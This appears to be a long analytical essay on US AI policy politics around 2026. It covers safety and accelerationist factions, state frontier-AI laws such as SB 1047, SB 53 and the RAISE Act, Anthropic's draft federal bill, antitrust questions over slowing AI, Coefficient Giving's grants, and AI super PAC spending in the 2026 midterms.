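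Transformer reports that early members of the AI safety field tried to work quietly because they feared publicity would set off a race, and says that in hindsight they weren't being paranoid. But they spoke much more openly to investors and engineers than to the public.

Landau-Taylor has shown that the movement was closely involved, but it is still unclear how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Thiel and Tallinn were not the only rich people interested in technology, and DeepMind's founders had already decided what they wanted to build. But a company that gets its first large investment a few years later may miss its chance to hire the best people.

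He expects the same mistake to happen again in Washington. He argues that if safety advocates convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will develop AI for the military, as it did with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. He also thinks buying time is pointless because American institutions are getting worse. Defenders of delay reply that they want the time for alignment research, which can accumulate even while governments decline. One Effective Altruism Forum commenter accepted that safety leaders had made poor decisions but still wanted slower progress, because it would give people longer to learn from the smaller disasters that a dangerous technology would probably cause first. This argument holds only if smaller disasters do come first, which Yudkowsky doubts.

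If the charge is even partly true, it weakens the claim that the movement is Luddite. But many of the people who helped start these companies are still building AI, while others now want to ban its most advanced form, so this history can't be used to describe both groups' current views.

### Maps with more than two camps

Recent guides to AI politics have replaced "doomers" and "accelerationists" with longer lists of factions. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that the Higher Ground Institute updated in November, lists six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills. Justen does not list the AI Populists separately. Gage describes them as mostly open to the technology but opposed to the people who control it. They would rather break up the power of technology companies than predict what a superintelligence might do.

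*AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used AI to summarise 400,000 tweets from about 740 prominent accounts and then grouped the accounts by their views. Two of the five groups focused on safety. One believed that good institutions and technical safeguards could make AGI safe, and the other thought disaster was likely. Of the other three groups, one wanted to build more capable systems, one wanted to spread open-source models, and one doubted that current methods would lead very far. None of the five groups was populist, probably because the post started from accounts that are prominent in discussions of AI, few of which belong to trade unionists or Bannon's followers.

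The maps differ partly because Justen and Gage looked in different places, but both divide the safety camp itself. The September edition of Gage's guide puts Yudkowsky and MIRI, who want to "shut it all down", on one side and Coefficient Giving and Anthropic on the other. Gage also notes that the safety camp uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, AI ethicists use it to mean preventing discrimination, and MAGA populists use it to mean protecting children, while the Tech Right sees it as regulatory capture in disguise. A politician who promises "AI safety" could be agreeing with any of the first three groups.

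Dividing groups into two sides causes similar confusion in elections. A campaign spending tracker sorts political groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", but Gage objects that "pro-safety" covers two factions with different aims. One is a network, partly funded by Anthropic, that wants binding rules for the most advanced AI. The other is the AI Populists, who want AI industry money, which would include Anthropic's, to become politically toxic.

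## Positions taken on legislation

A campaign group that lobbies on a bill has to take positions on particular clauses, which show more about what it wants than a label like "pro-safety" does. Those positions are stronger evidence than essays because they can lose the group allies, donors or access to officials. But they cover fewer topics, since AI groups rarely lobby on housing or nuclear reactors. Their records mostly show whether they want rules on frontier AI and how strict they think those rules should be.

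### From published plans to a ban

The main proposals run roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Published safety plans. A company tells the public how it tests for dangers and what it will do about them.
2. Incident reports. It tells the government when something goes seriously wrong.
3. Independent audits. Outsiders check whether it follows its plan.
4. Liability. Courts make it pay for harm that it carelessly caused.
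5. Licensing. It needs official permission to train or release a model.
6. Limits on computing power. Governments cap the chips or calculations that go into training.
7. A ban. Nobody may build AI beyond a certain level.

Liability is hard to place in this order. A libertarian might prefer it to audits, because a court steps in only after a company has hurt somebody. But it does little about human extinction, the danger safety advocates fear most, because nobody would be left to sue. A company that caused a smaller catastrophe might go bankrupt before paying for the damage. Soares proposed compulsory insurance for this reason, and most safety bills add duties that apply before any harm occurs.

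The heads of the leading companies have asked for regulation beyond the first few steps. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) compared their plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and might later be required before a model could be sold. Altman proposed an American-led forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies. All three based their plans on existing regulators, which suggests that they do not think regulation generally fails.

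| Group or person | Furthest step backed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | None | Essays of 2023 |
| Crawford | Testing and monitoring, but no licences | Published dialogue |
| Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Liability | A California bill, SB 1047 |
| Anthropic | Audits, with a judge deciding whether to block a model | Draft federal bill |
| Amodei | An agency that can block models, and limits on the pace of development | Essays |
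| Hassabis | Reviews that could become compulsory | Policy proposal |
| Altman | International certification | Newspaper article |
| Future of Life Institute | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public accepts it | Open letter |
| MIRI and PauseAI | A halt to the development of more capable AI | Public campaigns |

Anthropic and its chief executive have separate rows because Amodei's essays go further than the bill his company showed to Congress.

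### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level that few if any models had reached. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut their models down, hire an auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The attorney general could have sued a company that caused harm by breaking these rules. The penalty for a first violation would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

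The bill therefore used the first four steps but did not require a licence. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi, neither of whom is a libertarian.

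Anthropic's position was between support and opposition. An earlier version of the bill would have created a new state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue over careless safety practices before any catastrophe happened. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop both provisions, and he did so in August, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop something dangerous. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

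*网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes in detail a long post from December 2026 in which Amodei gave his own account. He had thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral, because all of them hated the bill far more than ordinary legislation. So he wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. This could be seen as rescuing the bill or as weakening it. The safety groups kept campaigning for the bill after the new regulator had been removed from it, so creating an agency was evidently not their main concern.

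The main argument against SB 1047 was that it would stifle innovation. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, gave a careful version of this argument while the bill was before the legislature. Economists had shown in 1974 that a society should lean towards caution when a choice would close off later ones, even if it is not averse to risk. But others pointed out in 1994 that a society that waits also loses whatever the innovation would have earned. Rinehart thought advocates of precaution usually left out this loss, and he was willing to accept even large existential risks if advanced AI reduced mortality. He also expected the bill to fail in court, probably for violating the First Amendment's protection of speech, among other things.

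Supporters replied that a company able to spend $100 million on one training run could afford an auditor. This answered the concern about start-ups well, but the concern about open-weight models less well, since a large developer might stop releasing them if it worried about being sued for what strangers did with them. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued that safety standards would help the industry by earning the public's trust, and said that "AI is poised to fuel profound advancements". He had an obvious reason to say this, since he was defending a bill against the charge that it would stifle innovation. Rinehart's impression is better evidence, because he disagreed with the advocates. After about a dozen meetings with them, he reported that existential risk motivated nearly all of them. He complained that they knew little about the law, but did not complain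 that they disliked technology.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He worried about innovation, but he also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in settings such as power grids or medical records. The second objection is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's, since meeting it would have required a law that covered many more companies.

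### The laws that followed

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, what California should do instead. They recommended transparency, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits or impose a general duty to prevent harm. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. The version the legislature had passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines ten times as high.

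| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
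| Yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $1 million |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the revenue threshold, deadline and fine for New York, where the fine for a later violation can reach $3 million. For a company at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, so these laws rely more on embarrassment than on fines to deter violations.

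Encode and Anthropic both backed SB 53. OpenAI asked California to exempt companies that had already accepted similar federal or European commitments. SB 53 was mild enough that the companies had little reason to fight it, since the largest ones were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Support for it is therefore much weaker evidence of a wish to regulate than support for SB 1047.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei believes Anthropic played a key part in passing it, and 凤凰网 reports that the company also pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Four of those five states lean Republican,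 so Anthropic apparently thought conservative legislatures might regulate AI too.

### Who gets to make the rules

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has divided people more sharply than any of these state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Supporters argued that start-ups couldn't follow fifty sets of rules, and that one state shouldn't regulate a product sold in every state. Safety groups and Amodei opposed the ban because Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

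Both sides took positions on federalism that were at odds with their general politics. Investors who complain about the federal government wanted it to have sole control over AI regulation, while safety advocates, whom Toner had criticised for wanting top-down control, defended the right of states to pass their own laws. But the advocates mostly seem to have defended the states because the states were passing laws and Congress wasn't. Once a serious federal bill appeared, many of them were willing to consider trading state authority for federal rules.

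The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would have outside evaluators assess companies for catastrophic risk, and would set standards and licensing requirements for those evaluators. In exchange, it would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but leave alone state laws on subjects such as child safety. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) uses the FRONTIER Act as the standard that a competing bill should meet. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

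### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

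Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies periodically, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

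Safety advocates were furious. Calvin, by then at Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Hashim collected the main complaints:

- Evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluator's.
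- The court would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. The bill didn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might be harder to stop than it is today.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

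Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

This dispute is a good test of the claim that safety advocates distrust regulation, because the draft includes limits on government that a cautious libertarian might want. The government must prove its case to an independent judge and can intervene only to prevent a short list of imminent disasters, and officials cannot invent new requirements. These are normal protections against an overbearing regulator, and the advocates objected to nearly all of them. They want a powerful regulator for frontier AI, whatever they think of regulators elsewhere. Mowshowitz, who is enthusiastic about other technologies, also objected. In a passage that Hashim quotes, he complained that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic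 than about its ability to enforce them against everyone.

Anthropic's explanations of the bill changed. In October, a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the company's published framework and that Congress should act on these sensible policies. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In December, Amodei replied to Bullock, who had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei said the text was only an attempt to turn the framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and was not even a first draft. He took responsibility for the mistakes but said he had never read the text.

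Cimino also said that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Lobbying records often don't show everything a group wants, because groups ask for what they think can pass. Someone who wants a worldwide ban may testify for a transparency law because it is the only bill on offer, and their testimony will look the same as that of someone who wants only the transparency law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but argues that a draft still sets the starting point for bargaining. It infers that Anthropic would be roughly content with a compromise that Mowshowitz finds unacceptable.

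A group that supports a bill is willing to impose at least that much regulation, and may want more. Opposition can also have different motives. Calvin could oppose a weak federal bill because it might prevent a stronger law, while Andreessen could oppose the same bill because it would regulate AI at all. The clauses a group asks to change are better evidence of its aims than whether it finally supports or opposes the bill.

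In November, Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wants it to slow frontier development generally and to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

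Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants AI companies to stop completely. He can hardly find words for how inadequate he considers Amodei's plan, under which the waits would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models. He had earlier compared the plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

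### A safety measure that needs less law enforcement

Amodei has also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could hold safety talks. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a deal among competitors to produce less as one of the clearest violations. An agreement among AI companies to train models more slowly looks a lot like such a deal. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

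Coordinating a slowdown carries legal risk for AI companies. Lawfare describes a leading AI company that expects to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably do the same. That promise is desirable for safety, but an antitrust lawyer might see it as an invitation to form a cartel. Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

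Few officials were sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics who usually disagree with the administration agreed with it here. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

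Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the two requests are consistent. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly will favour legal changes that slow it, whether new rules or exemptions from old ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea that safety advocates want more regulation for its own sake, because companies can also make more money by agreeing to compete less, and a cartel would ask for the same exemption.

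The companies may not need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government could authorise the cooperation without waiting for the federal government. Courts have long protected conduct that a state clearly approves and actively supervises, so under this route a public official would oversee the talks. A company that wanted only to discuss safety should accept that supervision, and its willingness to do so would be a better test of its motives than its request for a waiver.

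### Do narrow rules stay narrow?

Most of these bills don't regulate everyday uses of AI, such as a hospital's use of a chatbot or a bank's use of a credit-scoring program, and they usually place no duties on a start-up that builds on someone else's model. In July 2026 Axios found that none of the three company leaders wanted a broad crackdown on AI. The two federal drafts leave child safety laws to the states, which suggests that their authors considered child safety a separate problem.

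Some safety groups want wider rules. Encode Justice worked on algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and children's safety before it sponsored SB 1047, and it has called for an independent AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. This record suggests that its members are not libertarians who make an exception for AI. Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund could both sponsor the bill because it contained something each wanted.

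Amodei fits the techno-optimist description better. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models and suggested that agencies such as the FDA approve AI-discovered drugs faster, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He complains that government is too slow, both at stopping dangerous things and at letting good ones through. He also has a commercial reason to want faster approval of AI-discovered drugs, and he has put far more work into AI bills than into drug regulation.

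Opponents doubt that narrow rules will stay narrow. If there is only a single "Dial of Progress", a law about frontier models makes the next law about ordinary software easier to pass. Rinehart pointed out that Apple had withheld its new AI features from European iPhones because of strict regulation. Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law, not an AI safety law. The example shows that broad rules can leave consumers worse off, but it is little evidence about whether narrow rules become broad.

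The American record so far is mixed, though the rules have clearly become stricter. California required published plans in 2025, and Illinois added audits in 2026. Fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, the head of a company that had supported it was calling for speed limits. People who predicted in 2024 that stricter rules would follow transparency requirements were right. Supporters would answer that AI also became more dangerous over the same period, and that rules should change with the evidence.

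But lawmakers haven't extended these safety rules to many more companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only very large developers, and both are milder than the bill Newsom vetoed. However, a fixed revenue threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows, even if legislators don't widen the law.

The critics' other fear is regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market, and says that open-source models would suffer most. Hashim also accuses Anthropic of putting its business first, but on the grounds that its bill was too weak. A company could want both heavy rules for its rivals and light ones for itself, but that would be hard to achieve through a single federal standard when the rivals include Google.

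In August 2026, Amodei answered criticism of his views on regulation after a dispute with David Sacks, who said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei described two reflexive views. Silicon Valley libertarians think all regulation slows technology and gets captured by large companies, while people elsewhere think it restrains those companies and helps ordinary people. He thought both views were too simple, and that the answer "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

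## Grants, campaign money and alliances

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, pays for many of the groups that lobby on AI bills. It also funds people who want to make it easier to build flats, run clinical trials and connect power plants to the grid. Grants are more reliable evidence of what someone wants than essays, because the money could have gone elsewhere. But they only show what funders want, and most members of a movement don't decide where grants go.

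### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, promised to spend at least $120 million over three years on speeding up growth and science and lowering the cost of living. Alexander Berger is now the foundation's chief executive. Half the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and Patrick Collison, who helped launch progress studies, also contributed. Berger and Reid repeat the progress movement's usual complaint that even well-intentioned regulation is "artificially creating scarcity, raising costs and slowing progress". They blame zoning for housing shortages, environmental reviews for delays to green energy, and science agencies for overloading researchers with paperwork.

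The fund took over older work by the foundation, which had given almost $27 million for housing reform since 2015 and more than $20 million for innovation policy since 2021. One grantee, Open New York, helped to pass a zoning reform that city planners expect to produce 80,000 homes in 15 years. The foundation began funding both housing reform and AI safety in 2015, before the accelerationist movement existed, so the housing grants can't have been a response to it. The 2025 fund is easier to suspect of that motive, because critics were by then calling safety advocates enemies of progress. Some effective altruists doubted that promoting growth in rich countries was as good a use of money as the best charities for the poor, so they wondered whether the foundation was partly trying to win allies.

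The AI safety grants are much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below. The third row is the fund's minimum budget divided evenly over its three years.

| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
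| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Abundance and Growth Fund | Not yet launched | About $40 million | About $40 million |

At these rates the foundation will spend about $25 on AI safety in 2026 for every dollar it spends through the fund. In August alone it committed $352 million to AI safety, nearly three times the fund's budget for all three years. Its 2026 total would be almost twice the total Justen counted for the period since 2016.

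Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, explain why the foundation spends less on growth than on AI safety. They argue that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable but weak ones to guard against disasters, so a donor can add more by funding the neglected work. They think the median outcome from AI is likely to be positive, perhaps very positive, but that the worst outcomes are bad enough to justify spending most of the foundation's AI money on preventing them. Julian Hazell made much the same distinction in his argument with Barnett. The foundation also funds some uses of AI that companies neglect, including David Baker's work on designing vaccines.

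Most of the AI safety money doesn't fund work on regulation either. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. A libertarian could approve of both grants, since research doesn't restrict anyone. The billion dollars is therefore weak evidence of support for regulation.

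The foundation recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Watney had worked at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that the foundation helped start and that campaigns to lift constraints on innovation. A foundation that favored regulating new technology by default probably would not have hired him.

### Biology as a second exception

Berger and Oehlsen also say that some safety rules go too far, including the treatment of nuclear energy, environmental reviews that block clean power, and ethics boards that hold up low-risk research for months. They think opposition to vaccines and genetically modified crops has little basis. But they suspect the United States was too lax when it lifted its ban on funding gain-of-function research in 2017. It reinstated the ban in May 2025. Their views are close to what we would expect if the exception were principled.

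The foundation's Abundance and Growth Fund spends some of its money on "metascience", the study of how to fund and do science better. Better science could also help somebody engineer a pandemic, so the foundation reserves about 20% of its metascience money for work that should improve biosecurity. It believes this is enough for the whole portfolio to reduce biological risk. The figure is a judgement, and the staff disagree about how large the risk is. Matt Clancy, who leads the fund, found that the benefits of science far outweigh the forecast harms, excluding rare, extreme ones. The biosecurity team thinks those forecasts are far too low.

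Berger and Oehlsen's account of nuclear power differs from both Chau's and Alexander's. They blame the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island partly on missing safety measures, and say the backlash kept new plants from opening for 30 years. This is an overstatement, since reactors already under construction kept opening into the 1990s and utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident. But if they are right about the backlash, an industry that neglects safety early gets heavier restrictions later, and people who dislike regulation have a reason to pay for safety research now.

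### How far one portfolio can be trusted

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The portfolio therefore reflects the views of one couple and a few managers. They deliberately split the money among several "worldviews", so one team can push for faster reactors while another worries about AI, even if the teams disagree with each other. Like a survey average, the portfolio can combine views that no single person holds.

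Berger himself is a clearer case of a techno-optimist with a great deal of money to direct. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalls that he made some of the first grants to the movement for building more housing, and that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI. He changed his mind as people who expected rapid progress kept making better predictions than he did. He lists housing reform and AI safety among the foundation's biggest successes. He came to AI safety from global health and housing, and has no Extropian past.

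None of this is much evidence about the views of protesters, or of the many people who worry about AI without being paid to. The sources of the money may also change. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and reports that Anthropic executives favour Coefficient Giving. Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". Donors who got rich by building AI are unlikely to want to abolish it, and may prefer safety rules that their former employer can accept.

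### Who paid for the campaigns

Both sides of the argument over AI also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. The Leading the Future side spent $27.9 million of this, and safety and populist groups spent the other $44.4 million.

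| Network | Main donors | Stated aims | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost its three main competitive races in November and won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to a linked nonprofit), Dario Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier AI, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
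| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (populist) | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money politically toxic | Every candidate they opposed in November lost |

The totals depend on whether one counts money spent or money given. The $72.3 million in spending comes from a tracker that collects Federal Election Commission filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that found $79 million spent across 68 seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and investors gave over $180 million, including Anthropic's gifts.

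Leading the Future's figures are hard to reconcile. It said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported, yet it finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed its filings before the vote and found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The $27.9 million is therefore best read as the amount the network openly spent for or against particular candidates.

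Committees had to report on the final weeks by 3 December. Those reports could reveal late donors and other payments, but they probably won't change the candidate totals much, since super PACs have to report late spending on candidates within a day or two. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the total for President Trump's main super PAC at about $471 million, more than six times what all the AI groups spent.

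Andreessen's side was outspent despite his wealth. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The donors on the other side included AI researchers and Jacob Eliosoff, an effective altruist who runs a cryptocurrency fund. Eliosoff had watched the crypto industry scare politicians into silence in 2024 and didn't want AI companies to do the same. He gave to candidates of both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. These candidates might regulate AI, but as a crypto investor Eliosoff is unlikely to oppose new technology in general.

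### A Democratic year

The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They flipped at least seven Senate seats (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*) and, by Gage's later count, more than 40 House seats. The populists' record looks less impressive given those gains. Gage counts eleven defeats out of eleven, but this includes Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both populist groups opposed him. A Democratic wave could explain the defeats of nine of the ten people who lost, who were Republicans, but not that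 of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

Party accounts for most of the other results too. In Florida's 25th district, the one race on Gage's list that reversed the usual pattern, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, won, apparently because he was a Democrat.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) looked for an effect by rating every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (a booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it was published, 13 were boosters. This means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Newsweek also found that the parties were close on most AI questions but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters who were angry with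 Republicans about prices would therefore have removed many supporters of data centres even if they weren't thinking about AI.

The advertisements make an effect even harder to isolate, because many of them weren't about AI, and any votes those ads moved didn't come from changing anyone's mind about it. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found super PACs with bland names such as Jobs and Democracy, which belongs to Public First, running ads that never mentioned AI.

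An exit poll that Gage cites found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That suggests the subject mattered to voters, but the question did not separate fears about electricity bills from fears about superintelligence. Measuring the effect of the campaign money would require comparing similar candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without AI spending.

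### Allies who want less building

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Party loyalty mattered less in these votes than in candidate races, but towns that hold them tend to be ones where people already object. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) celebrated the results as a defeat for AI and tech oligarchs and called them just a beginning. Brian Merchant, who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, would probably not mind being called a Luddite, a label that safety advocates work hard to reject.

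Many safety advocates want to slow AI, and a ban on data centres might do that. But the ban's supporters often rely on the local vetoes and slow permits that Coefficient Giving pays people to remove. Safety advocates who also want more houses and power lines have to decide whether to ally with those supporters.

One effective altruist, who quit a job to work on one of AI's dangers, has described feeling torn about AI. They fear that it will help ordinary people create pandemics, make totalitarian control easier to maintain, and take charge of critical systems without good safeguards. But they also tend to favor building things. They think people wildly exaggerate AI's use of energy and water, and that more solar power and desalination could supply both. They also expect people to spend more time on art because of AI. They take some everyday complaints about AI seriously, including job losses,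 scams and cheating at school.

Their difficulty is that critics with bad arguments want the same outcome they do. Political movements usually succeed by accepting allies with very different values. But they think the habit of stressing whatever is bad about a change has already done great harm to housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. For now they still object to arguments that seem wrong, but they try harder to mention points of agreement. Someone replied that they could probably do more good elsewhere than by correcting people who already roughly agreed with them.

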